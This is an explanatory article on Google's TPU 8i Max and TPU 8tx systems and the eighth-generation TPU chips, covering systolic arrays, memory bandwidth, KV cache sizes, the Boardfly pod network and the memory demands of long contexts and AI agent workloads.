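# Google's TPU 8i Max and TPU 8tx: two specialized systems in the eighth TPU generation

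## What did Google announce in November 2026?

On 9 November 2026, Google announced two computing systems that run on its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), processors it designs for the arithmetic of neural networks. The first, TPU 8i Max, is for AI models that process very long inputs. The second, TPU 8tx, is for organisations that want to run a model on sensitive data while keeping both hidden from whoever operates the machine. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, announced the systems in a blog post, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026).

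In November 2026, Google announced TPU 8i Max and TPU 8tx, two systems built from chips it had introduced that April. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* had presented those chips as TPU 8t, for training AI models, and TPU 8i, for running them. TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package. TPU 8tx keeps the TPU 8t chip and changes the machine around it, most visibly by replacing Google's own host processor with one from AMD. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, citing the hardware site ServeTheHome, reported that both systems are configurations of existing chips, but Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, described "two new specialized silicon chips".

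The "very long inputs" of TPU 8i Max refer to the context window, the amount of text, code, audio or video that a model can take into account at once. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's Gemini model has a window of 1 million tokens, which Dotson puts at roughly 750,000 words or 1,500 pages. Google says on its Google Cloud product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, that TPU 8i Max has twice the computing power, fast on-chip memory and main memory speed of TPU 8i, and that twice as much silicon fits into the same rack space.

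Google offers TPU 8tx to governments and regulated companies mainly for confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it. A bank or a ministry can encrypt its files on disk and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt them in memory before it can work on them. Google says TPU 8tx also suits small-scale training.

### What a TPU does

A neural network stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers called weights. To run the network, a computer converts the input into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. Both sets of numbers are arranged in rectangular grids called matrices, so most of the work is matrix multiplication. A general-purpose processor (CPU) can do this, and so can a graphics processor (GPU), which chip designers first developed for images and simulations. Google Cloud contrasts both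 with the TPU, which its engineers designed only for AI.

The central part of a TPU is its matrix unit, a grid of small arithmetic cells called a *systolic array*. Numbers move through the grid in step, one cell per clock cycle. Each cell multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total.

Suppose the input has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Matrix multiplication pairs each input row with each column of weights, so the first entry of the answer is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. The whole answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

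Each cell of the array holds one weight, which stays in place. Input numbers enter from the left and move one cell right at each step. Running totals move down. The upper cells receive the first number of each input row (1, then 3). The lower cells receive the second number (2, then 4) one step later, so each number arrives with the total from above.

| Step | Upper left (weight 5) | Upper right (weight 6) | Lower left (weight 7) | Lower right (weight 8) |
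|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

After four steps, all four answers have come out at the bottom of the array. The array has done eight multiplications and read eight numbers from memory, four inputs and four weights. A processor that fetched both factors for every multiplication would have needed sixteen reads, and it would also have had to store the partial totals between multiplications.

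Eight reads is a small saving, but the saving grows with the grid. Multiplying two matrices of *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*³ multiplications. The naive processor makes 2*n*³ reads and the systolic array makes 2*n*², so the array uses each number it reads in *n* multiplications. According to an AI-written sample report on Google's developer site, the grid in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, measures 256 by 256 cells, up from 128 by 128. A grid of that size uses each number it reads in 256 multiplications. CPUs and GPUs also reuse data, through caches and registers, so the real difference is smaller than this comparison suggests. Reuse still matters because fetching a number from memory usually takes far more time and energy than multiplying it.

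The table also shows why a chip's peak speed is a poor guide to its speed in use. Each of the four cells worked in only two of the four steps. An *n*-by-*n* array needs *m* + 2*n* − 2 steps to process *m* rows of input, and each cell works in only *m* of them. With a thousand input rows, the two-by-two grid above would be busy 99.8% of the time. With a single input row, a 256-by-256 grid would take 511 steps, and each cell would work in only one. Real chips avoid much of this idle time by overlapping successive multiplications, but a published peak still assumes that every cell works on every step.

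Peak speeds are measured in petaflops, or quadrillions of arithmetic operations per second, and depend on how many bits each number has. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less memory and smaller circuits. Google quotes the eighth generation's peak speeds in FP4, a four-bit format with sixteen possible bit patterns. All peak speeds below are in FP4 unless otherwise noted.

### Training and inference

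Training sets a model's weights. The computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Inference runs the trained model to produce output without changing the weights.

Training and inference strain different parts of the hardware. A training run can process many examples at once, so each weight the chip loads is applied to many rows of input and the array stays full. The difficulty is that thousands of chips have to exchange their corrections to the weights repeatedly over weeks. In inference, a person or program is waiting for an answer, which a language model usually produces one token at a time. Few input rows are available for each weight, so the speed depends less on the arithmetic than on how fast the weights arrive from memory. Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs*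 likewise says that training needs computing throughput and fast links between chips, while real-time inference needs memory bandwidth (the amount of data that memory can deliver per second) and short delays.

The product names separate training from inference more neatly than the chips' uses do. Google Cloud also recommends TPU 8i, the inference chip, for post-training, when developers refine a model after pre-training, the main phase of training. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and developers use the scores to update the model's weights. Writing those answers is inference, even though it happens during training. Google sells TPU 8tx chiefly for inference, but it uses the training chip.

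### From chip to system

A TPU chip is a piece of silicon that carries the matrix units and a small amount of very fast memory, called SRAM. The model is far too large for SRAM, so its weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of HBM, 750 times its 384 megabytes of SRAM. The chip and HBM together form a package, the unit that a manufacturer mounts on a circuit board. A package can hold more than one processor chip, as it does in TPU 8i Max.

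Each group of TPUs depends on a host CPU, an ordinary server processor that starts the TPUs, prepares their input and runs the surrounding software. The host in TPU 8t and TPU 8i is Axion, Google's own CPU, which uses the Arm instruction set common in phones. TPU 8tx uses an AMD EPYC host, which runs x86, the instruction set of most servers. Google Cloud has also given TPU 8t a direct route from storage to the chips, so training data can bypass the host and arrive sooner.

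Large models need many chips at once, and a dedicated network joins the chips into a pod. Pods of the previous generation, Ironwood, have 9,216 chips, and TPU 8t pods have up to 9,600. Customers can rent part of a pod, called a slice, and program it as if it were one machine. They write code in frameworks such as PyTorch or JAX, and a compiler translates it for the hardware.

A *system* here means TPU chips together with their host processors, network and racks. When Google presented the eighth generation in April, Google Cloud described "two distinct chips and specialized systems". The generation now has two chips and four systems, which the table compares. Its entries for silicon and host follow Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Despite its title, the article identifies the silicon in both new systems as existing TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips.

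| System | Purpose | Silicon | Host CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | Large-scale pre-training | TPU 8t | Axion (Arm) |
| TPU 8i | Inference and post-training | TPU 8i | Axion (Arm) |
| TPU 8tx | Confidential inference; small-scale training | TPU 8t | Fifth-generation AMD EPYC (x86) |
| TPU 8i Max | Work with very long contexts | Two TPU 8i chips in one package | Not stated |

Some of what Google announced applies to whole systems rather than individual chips. The doubled figures for TPU 8i Max are for a package containing two chips, so they don't show an improvement in the chip itself. EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026) reports AMD's account that TPU 8tx's protection combines encryption features of the EPYC host, security features in the TPU, and a check of each TPU's identity and settings. TPU 8tx also uses TPU 8i's chip-to-chip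 network, Boardfly. Two systems with the same silicon can therefore differ in what they protect and how quickly they respond.

### From the first TPU to Ironwood

Google designed the first TPU more than a decade ago for its own services, and Vahdat names voice recognition and language translation among the reasons. Google had found that no hardware on the market could meet the demand, according to Google Cloud's history of the chip. The first TPU could only run finished models; the second generation, in 2017, could also train them. Pods then grew from 4,096 chips for TPU v4 in 2022 to 8,960 for TPU v5p in 2023 and 9,216 for Ironwood in 2025, according to Wccftech's (2025) report on a Google talk at the Hot Chips conference. Peak speed per chip rose from 275 to 459 to 4,614 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) over the same three models, but the last figure overstates the increase because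 it is for eight-bit numbers and the earlier two are for sixteen-bit numbers. Trillium came shortly before Ironwood, with 4.7 times the peak speed per chip of TPU v5e, a smaller relative of v5p. Google launched Ironwood, the seventh generation, in April 2025 as its first TPU "designed specifically for inference", in the words of insideHPC's *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU* (2025), although the original TPU also did only inference. A full Ironwood pod draws nearly 10 megawatts.

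### Where the facts come from

Google has published few specifications for the two new systems. It has described their purposes, the silicon, the EPYC host and the doublings in TPU 8i Max. Information about what the EPYC processor does inside TPU 8tx comes mostly from AMD, which has a commercial interest because it sells the processor.

Some details appeared only in press reports. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, told reporters that selected customers will be able to install TPU 8tx in their own data centres, according to TechRadar, which cites the trade publication Data Center Knowledge. Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips* (2026), which links to the news site Quartz, describes both systems as "arriving next year", while Google Cloud lists all four systems only as "coming soon".

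Other numbers are derived from published specifications. Tom's Hardware gives TPU 8i Max a peak of about 20.2 petaflops, twice the 10.1 petaflops of TPU 8i, and labels the figure as derived. This figure is safe enough, since Google promises double the compute. Memory capacity is less certain. Google promises double the HBM *bandwidth*, but Dotson reported this as double the high-bandwidth memory, which is a claim about capacity. Two TPU 8i chips with all their HBM would have 576 gigabytes between them, and Google may well build that, but it has not given a capacity and Tom's Hardware leaves the entry open.

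According to TechRadar, the Taiwanese outlet INSIDE reports that TPU 8tx has the same 12.6 petaflops and 216 gigabytes of memory as TPU 8t. Tom's Hardware lists both figures as not stated. The two systems use the same silicon, so their peak performance is probably the same, though Google could still run the TPU 8tx chips at a different clock speed or fit a different amount of memory.

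## How do the TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips differ?

Google designed TPU 8t to do as much arithmetic as possible across thousands of chips, and TPU 8i to fetch data and exchange small messages quickly. TPU 8i is physically larger and has a third more memory, but its peak speed is a fifth lower. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, by Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) of Google Cloud, gives the main specifications. The table compares them with those of the previous generation, Ironwood, which come from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, a paper by Google engineers Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026).

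| Per chip, unless noted | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (petaflops) | 4.6 (FP8) | 12.6 | 10.1 | Google |
| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB | Google |
| HBM bandwidth | 7,300 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s | Google |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 6 | 8 | Google |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB | Google |
| Links to other chips in the pod | 9.6 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s | Google |
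| Pod network | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly | Google |
| Chips in the largest pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 | Google |
| Peak operations per byte of HBM bandwidth | 630 | 1,930 | 1,170 | Derived |

Press reports differ from the table in a few places. For example, heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* lists four HBM stacks on TPU 8t, but ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google showed six at the Hot Chips conference. Six is almost certainly right, because it gives TPU 8t 36 gigabytes per stack, the same as TPU 8i.

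TPU 8t has 12.5% more memory than Ironwood but about 11% less memory bandwidth. Based on the table, the likely cause is that TPU 8t has fewer memory stacks, since each one is faster, at about 1,090 GB/s compared with about 910 GB/s for Ironwood. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, citing the trade publication Next Platform, says instead that Google chose slower memory to save money.

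The peak speed of TPU 8i is the least certain entry. Gupta and Mugazambi label the 10.1 petaflops as FP4. *Google's TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck* (Bajarin, 2026) describes a Google slide that lists a full TPU 8i pod at 11.6 exaflops (11,600 petaflops) in the eight-bit format FP8, which is also 10.1 petaflops for each of the pod's 1,152 chips. Either the chip runs both formats at the same speed or one of Google's labels is wrong. The calculations below use the FP4 label.

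### Arithmetic against memory bandwidth

The last row of the table gives each chip's peak speed divided by its HBM bandwidth. TPU 8t can do 12.6 quadrillion operations per second and read 6.528 trillion bytes per second, or about 1,930 operations per byte. The ratio for TPU 8i is about 1,170. If a program does fewer operations per byte than its chip's ratio, the arithmetic units are idle some of the time because memory can't supply data fast enough.

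Suppose a chip is running a model for one user, and the model has 100 billion weights in FP4, which take up 50 gigabytes. For each new token, the chip has to read every weight once and do two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of 200 billion operations.

| Time per token, one request | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 7.7 ms | 5.8 ms |
| Arithmetic | 0.016 ms | 0.020 ms |

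TPU 8i finishes the token in about a quarter less time despite its lower peak speed. On both chips the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Serving requests in a batch uses some of that idle time, because the arithmetic grows with each request but the chip still reads the weights only once. The arithmetic and the reading take equal time at about 290 requests on TPU 8i and 480 on TPU 8t. This calculation leaves out the KV cache, the stored results for earlier tokens, which adds to the reading. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow down each answer. According to ServeTheHome, Google's speaker at Hot Chips likewise said that the cost of inference climbs quickly as the permitted delay shrinks.

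Training batches contain many thousands of tokens, well over 480, so arithmetic limits training speed. On these batches, TPU 8t is up to 25% faster than TPU 8i. Extra memory bandwidth would add cost but barely increase speed.

The ratio affects what a job costs on each chip, but Vahdat says both can run various workloads. He also explains that Google had to commit to separate designs early because chips take much longer to develop than software, and because the company had forecast the growth in inference several years before.

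### What TPU 8t adds for training

TPU 8t keeps the SparseCore, a small processor that TPUs have included alongside their matrix units since the second generation. Google designed it for recommendation systems. These systems store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every video, product or user. Each embedding is a row in a table that can be far larger than one chip's memory. To rank a few videos, the system has to collect a few rows scattered across the table. Matrix units are bad at this because it involves almost no multiplication. The SparseCore fetches and combines the rows while the matrix unit does other work, and it typically takes up only about 5% of a chip's area and power, according to Jouppi and colleagues.

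Recommendation models have since become a smaller part of Google's work. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, make up 74% of its 2026 workload on training TPUs. The SparseCore is still useful because many large language models now also handle scattered data. A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model divides most of its weights into separate sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The chips must sort the tokens by expert, send them out and gather the results. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* explains that this work follows nearly the same pattern as looking up embeddings, so the SparseCore can do much of it.

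Google also resized TPU 8t's vector unit, which handles the steps between matrix multiplications, so that more of those steps overlap with the multiplications. Gupta and Mugazambi also list an "LLM Decoder Engine" among the chip's features but don't explain it.

A full TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips, with a total of two petabytes of HBM and 121 exaflops. Pod size matters because chips communicate much faster inside a pod than between pods. Each chip has 19.2 terabits per second of links within its pod, counting both directions, but only 400 gigabits per second to Virgo, the network outside. Even if the Virgo figure covers just one direction, the links inside the pod are 24 times as fast. Virgo can connect 134,000 chips in one data centre. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) says that Google can join more than a million chips across several sites for larger runs.

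With so many chips, some will fail during any long training run. Google measures the effect using *goodput*, the share of time in which training makes useful progress. Goodput reached 97% for Gemini 1.0, trained on TPU v4, and 93% for Gemini 2.5, trained at a larger scale across several TPU v5p pods. The target for TPU 8t is above 97%. Over a 60-day run, raising goodput from 93% to 97% adds 2.4 days of useful training.

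### What TPU 8i adds for inference

TPU 8i has three times as much SRAM as TPU 8t. According to StorageReview, on-chip SRAM is roughly ten times as fast as HBM, so data that fits in SRAM reaches the matrix units much sooner. Vahdat says Google sized the SRAM for the KV cache of reasoning models, and that the chip can keep a model's "active working set entirely on-chip".

*Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that helps TPU designers analyse simulations. Google engineers used it to compare Ironwood with TPU 8i and find out when the extra SRAM helped. It helped MoE models with fewer than 64 experts when the delay had to stay below two seconds, because the chip could hold the experts' weights in SRAM, or load them there ahead of time, instead of waiting for HBM. The benefit faded with more experts or a looser time limit.

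That limit excludes some prominent models. Qwen3.5-397B, the open-weight model Google started with when adapting its new PyTorch software for TPUs, has 512 experts (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*). If the simulations are right, tripling the SRAM would do little to help this model.

TPU 8i also has a new unit, the Collectives Acceleration Engine (CAE), in place of Ironwood's four SparseCores. A *collective* is an operation in which several cores or chips combine their results. In the earlier matrix example, the first entry of the answer was 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. If the weight 5 is on one chip and the weight 7 is on another, the first chip gets 5, the second gets 14, and they must add these to get 19. Chips running a large model together have to do this repeatedly for each token, and they usually cannot start the next step until the sum is ready.

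Collectives are small and frequent during inference, so the time needed to start each one matters more than in training, where each collective moves a lot of data and accounts for a small part of a long step. Ibarra and colleagues report that Google's engineers raised throughput on Ironwood by 4% to 14% in tests with long inputs by moving one kind of collective from the main cores to the SparseCores. Small collectives could become slower, though, because handing them to the SparseCores took longer than it saved, so the software now leaves those on the main cores.

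Google put the CAE on a separate piece of silicon beside the network connections. It can add numbers arriving from other chips without sending them to the main cores or HBM. Google says this cuts the on-chip delay of collectives by up to a factor of five. The effect on the time to generate a whole answer depends on the share of that time collectives took before. If they took 20% of the time per token, and all of that was on-chip delay, a fivefold cut would save 16% of the time per token. xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* notes that Google has not stated an overall gain.

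### How data crosses a pod

The CAE cannot shorten the path between chips, which depends on the layout of the pod's network. Engineers measure that path in hops, each a direct link between two chips.

In a row of 16 chips, each wired to its neighbours, a message from one end to the other takes 15 hops. If a cable joins the two ends, the row becomes a ring, and no chip is more than eight hops from any other because a message can take the shorter way round. In a 3D torus, the chips form a block in which every row, column and stack is a ring, so each chip has six neighbours.

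In a torus of 8×8×16 chips, 1,024 in all, a message may have to go halfway round a ring in each direction:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops

The average distance is half that, eight hops. Google assembles these blocks from cubes of 4×4×4 chips. Electrical cables connect the chips inside a cube, and optical fibres run from its faces to *optical circuit switches*, which steer light with tiny movable mirrors. If a chip fails, operators can therefore replace its cube with a working cube elsewhere in the pod without moving any cables.

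The longest route between chips grows with the pod. *Shiftfly* (Krause, 2026), a study of TPU networks from outside Google, estimates that this route is about 33 hops in a full TPU 8t pod. Google has not published the pod's shape, but if it is 20×20×24, which would use exactly 9,600 chips, the longest route would be 32 hops.

Training tolerates such distances because most of its messages go to a neighbouring chip. To add up the corrections to a set of weights, each chip in a ring sends part of its numbers to the next chip, which adds its own and passes the sum on. All the links are in use at once, and each message travels only one hop at a time.

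MoE models create a different kind of traffic because their experts are spread over many chips, and a token may need an expert on any of them. The token's data has to travel there and back in every MoE layer, and the slowest message can hold up the next layer. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 58 such layers, so each token's data makes 116 one-way trips. The worst case is 1,856 hops per token if each trip takes 16 hops, compared with 812 if each takes seven.

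Seven is the maximum in Boardfly, the network Google designed for TPU 8i. It has three levels:

- **Board:** four chips, each linked directly to the other three.
- **Group:** eight boards, or 32 chips. Copper cables link every board directly to every other.
- **Pod:** 36 groups, or 1,152 chips. Optical links, through the same kind of switch as in the torus, connect every group directly to every other.

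Krause traces the longest route, which takes seven hops. A message first crosses its own board to the chip that has a cable to the correct neighbouring board (one hop). It follows the cable (two), crosses the second board to the chip with an optical link to the destination group (three), and takes that link (four). Inside the destination group, it crosses a board, follows a cable and crosses another board (five to seven). Krause also simulated the whole pod and measured a maximum of seven hops.

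Google describes the board inconsistently. Gupta and Mugazambi call it a "four-chip ring" in one passage, but a caption describes the four chips as fully connected. In a ring of four, opposite chips are two hops apart, and the longest route through the pod could reach 11 hops. The seven-hop figure therefore fits only the fully connected version.

Google compares Boardfly's longest route, seven hops, with the 16 hops of the 8×8×16 torus, a reduction of 56%. The comparison is fair in terms of size, because the torus has 1,024 chips and up to 1,024 of the pod's 1,152 chips are active at once. A torus with all 1,152 chips, arranged as 8×12×12, would also have a longest route of 16 hops.

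Boardfly keeps routes short by linking every group directly to every other group, which limits its size. Each group has 40 optical links and uses 35 of them when there are 36 groups. At most 41 groups, or 1,312 chips, could connect this way. A larger network would need another level, and each level adds four hops by Krause's count. A torus needs only six links per chip at any size, so it still suits a pod of 9,600 chips.

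Latency does not fall in exact proportion to the number of hops, since the time per hop also matters. Google claims up to 50% lower latency for communication-heavy workloads. Kushnir and colleagues provide some support by simulating the same MoE workload on both networks, with the same batch size and division of the model among chips. The chips had to wait for the network on the torus, while computation limited the speed on Boardfly. The researchers did not publish how much time this saved.

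### Google's performance claims

In April, Google compared both chips with Ironwood. Gupta and Mugazambi say that TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar in large-scale training, while TPU 8i delivers up to 80% more performance per dollar in inference, "particularly at low-latency targets for large MoE models". They say both chips deliver up to twice the performance per watt. These are Google's own figures, and it has not said which models, prices or settings it used.

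Sources don't always state the conditions on the 80% figure. Vahdat's announcement omits "up to" and adds that businesses can serve nearly twice as many customers at the same cost. Google Cloud limits the figure to low-latency inference for large MoE models.

Google's claim that TPU 8t offers 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar may depend on the number format. TPU 8t's peak speed is also 2.7 times Ironwood's, but that figure compares TPU 8t in FP4 with Ironwood in FP8. Google's claim of "nearly 3x" the computing power per pod, 121 exaflops against 42.5, uses the same formats. Ironwood has no FP4 circuits and runs FP4 no faster than FP8, so the comparison is reasonable for a developer who can train largely in four bits. Google has not published TPU 8t's FP8 speed. If it is half the FP4 speed, as on many chips, TPU 8t is about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood in FP8.

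TPU 8i has 18% more memory bandwidth than Ironwood, which explains only a small part of the claimed 80% improvement for inference. The rest would have to come from the SRAM, the CAE, Boardfly, shorter number formats or a lower cost per chip, and Google has not said how much each contributes.

Nobody outside Google has published a test of either chip. There is also little independent data on Ironwood, the baseline. The Decoder reported that Google submitted no Ironwood results to version 6.0 of MLPerf Inference, the industry's standard benchmark. Ibarra and colleagues published the first third-party inference results for Ironwood in September 2026, using software that Google's engineers had helped to tune. Running Qwen3.5-397B at 100 tokens per second for each user, Ironwood cost about 18 cents per million tokens. The 80% improvement in performance per dollar that Google claims would lower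 that to about 10 cents, but Google has not said whether the claim covers a model with so many experts.

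## Why do long contexts and groups of agents run short of memory?

A language model computes intermediate results for every token in its context and reuses them for each later token. It stores these results in the KV cache, which grows with the context and can be several times larger than the model's weights at a million tokens. The chip has to hold the cache in memory and read it back for each new token, so a long conversation requires both memory capacity and bandwidth. Google built TPU 8i Max to ease this problem, and Google Cloud says the system's doublings are there "so that large workloads do not stall".

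AI agents add to the demand for memory. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a test program and adding each result to its context. A company may run dozens of agents at once, each with its own cache.

### Prefill and decode

A language model runs in two phases. In *prefill*, it processes the input and fills the KV cache. In *decode*, it produces the output one token at a time.

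Both phases rely on *attention*, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. For every token, each layer calculates a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The chip multiplies the token's query by the keys of all earlier tokens to score how relevant each one is, then adds up their values, weighted by the scores. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the chip can store them in the key-value (KV) cache.

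During prefill, all the input tokens are available at once, so the chip can use each weight and key it loads thousands of times, much as in training. During decode, each conversation has only one new token, so the chip does only a few operations with each weight, key and value it loads.

Nvidia's *Co-Designing AI Model Attention for Fast, Interactive Long-Context Inference* gives formulas for the number of operations attention does per byte of memory traffic. A layer performs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and most current models let several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. With eight query heads per KV head and one byte per value, the formulas give about 58,000 operations per byte for the prefill of a 32,768-token input and about 16 for decode. TPU 8i can do about 1,170 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so arithmetic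 limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode. During attention in decode, the chip runs at less than 2% of its peak arithmetic speed.

Prefill loses this advantage when most of the input is already in the cache. An agent sends its whole context back to the model at every step, but only the latest tool result is new. The chip therefore processes a few hundred new tokens against a very large cache. Nvidia notes that prefill then behaves like decode.

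### The size of the cache

The formula for the KV cache follows from what the chip stores:

bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head dimension is how many numbers each of them contains. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and one byte per value:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 1 = 163,840 bytes per token

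The cache for a million tokens takes up about 164 GB, more than half of TPU 8i's 288 GB of HBM. At 8,601 GB/s, the chip takes about 19 milliseconds to read the cache once, which limits this conversation to about 52 tokens per second even if the chip reads nothing else. If the model has 100 billion weights in FP4, as in the earlier example, the chip must read another 50 GB per token, and the limit falls to 40.

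The size of a model's cache can't be reliably estimated from its number of weights. Figures in *MosaicKV* (2026), a study of cache compression, imply about 131,000 bytes per token for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B has almost four times as many weights but needs only about 98,000 bytes per token.

Recalculating the cache each time would be far slower than storing it. If the example model has 64 query heads, attention over a million input tokens takes about 1.3 quintillion operations, or more than two minutes at TPU 8i's peak speed. Doubling the context length quadruples this work.

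An operator can exceed 52 tokens per second in two ways. One is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so a single read of the cache can yield several tokens. The other is to divide the cache among chips. With one KV head on each of eight chips, each chip reads its share in 2.4 milliseconds, but this occupies eight chips, and they have to combine their results in every layer. With more than eight chips, the operator would have to duplicate KV heads or divide the cache by tokens instead.

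### The memory wall

Engineers call the widening gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed the *memory wall*. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). Ma and Patterson, who both work at Google, expect the gap to keep growing.

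Adding HBM is expensive. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary server memory (DDR4) became 46% cheaper between 2022 and 2025. Prices of all memory then jumped in 2026 because of unexpected demand.

SRAM is faster than HBM and uses much less energy. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), reading from DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as reading from memory on the chip. But TPU 8i has only 384 MB of SRAM, which would hold about 2,300 tokens of the example model's cache. A million tokens would fill the SRAM of 427 chips. Gupta and Mugazambi's claim that the cache can stay on the chip therefore makes sense for short contexts, models with small caches, or caches spread over many chips. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq originally relied on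 SRAM alone, and both later had to add external memory.

### Batches and groups of agents

Batching lets many conversations share a single read of the weights, but each conversation's cache must still be read separately because, as imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* points out, every user has a different one.

The table shows what happens when a single TPU 8i runs as many conversations as its memory can hold alongside 50 GB of weights. All the figures are derived, on the assumption that the chip reads at full speed and nothing else slows it down.

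| Context per conversation (tokens) | Cache per conversation | Conversations that fit | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.33 GB | 726 | 30 | 21,700 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 GB | 145 | 30 | 4,300 |
| 100,000 | 16.4 GB | 14 | 31 | 430 |
| 1,000,000 | 164 GB | 1 | 40 | 40 |

The speed of each conversation hardly changes, because reading a full memory takes about 33 milliseconds regardless of what it contains, but the total output falls by a factor of more than 500. If the chip costs the same to run in each case, each token in the million-token conversation costs over 500 times as much as one in a 2,000-token conversation.

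Agents that work on the same material can share part of the cache. If 30 coding agents each start with the same 200,000 tokens of source code and then add 50,000 tokens of their own, separate caches would take 1,229 GB. Storing the cache for the common code once cuts the total by 77%, to 279 GB. Even then, the caches and the weights together are too big for one TPU 8i.

This kind of sharing, called prefix sharing, works only if the prompts are identical from the first token through the end of the shared part. A token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so the same file produces a different cache if an agent reads it after a different file. If someone edits a line near the start of the code, the server has to recalculate the cache for everything after that line. Sharing saves bandwidth only if the software processes the agents together, so that the chip loads each block of shared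 cache once and compares it with all their queries, instead of reading the same block 30 times.

An agent's cache also takes up memory while the agent isn't computing on the chip. When an agent runs a test or waits for a web page, the server can keep the cache in HBM, move it to slower storage, or delete it and recompute it later. Keeping it in HBM leaves less room for other agents.

### Measurements of agent workloads

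Speed tests of AI hardware have mostly used fixed lengths, such as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but agents have much longer inputs and shorter outputs. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that replays the timing and lengths of real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the median request in the benchmark's 393 sessions has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and 44% of sessions include subagents, helpers that the main agent starts. At that median, each agent would need 23 GB of cache in the example model, and a TPU 8i could hold ten such caches. The sample leaves out sessions with fewer than 20 requests, so it probably overstates the context of an ordinary coding session.

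*DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports shorter contexts but the same pattern. Its traces of coding tasks, collected with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, average 157 rounds and a context of 32,700 tokens. Each round adds an average of 429 tokens, so 98.7% of the input is already in the cache. Without the stored cache, the model would have to process about 76 times as many tokens. With so much of the input cached, loading the cache from storage becomes the main limit on speed.

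The most detailed measurements come from *TripleKV* (Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues, 2026), which tested up to 20 agents at once with Qwen3-30B-A3B on one Nvidia H100 NVL GPU. Loading the model left 32 GiB of memory free for caches (a gibibyte, GiB, is about 7% more than a gigabyte). The agents did research, browsing and command-line tasks, with prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. With 20 agents, the caches came to 127 GiB, about four times the free memory. The GPU processed only four to nine requests at a time, however many agents were running. On average, up to half of the agents were waiting for the server to bring back their caches.

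The standard rule for clearing space, which removes the cache that has gone unused for longest, made the waiting worse. That cache often belonged to an agent that was waiting for a tool and would soon need it again. Up to 76% of requests had to wait for data from a solid-state drive (SSD).

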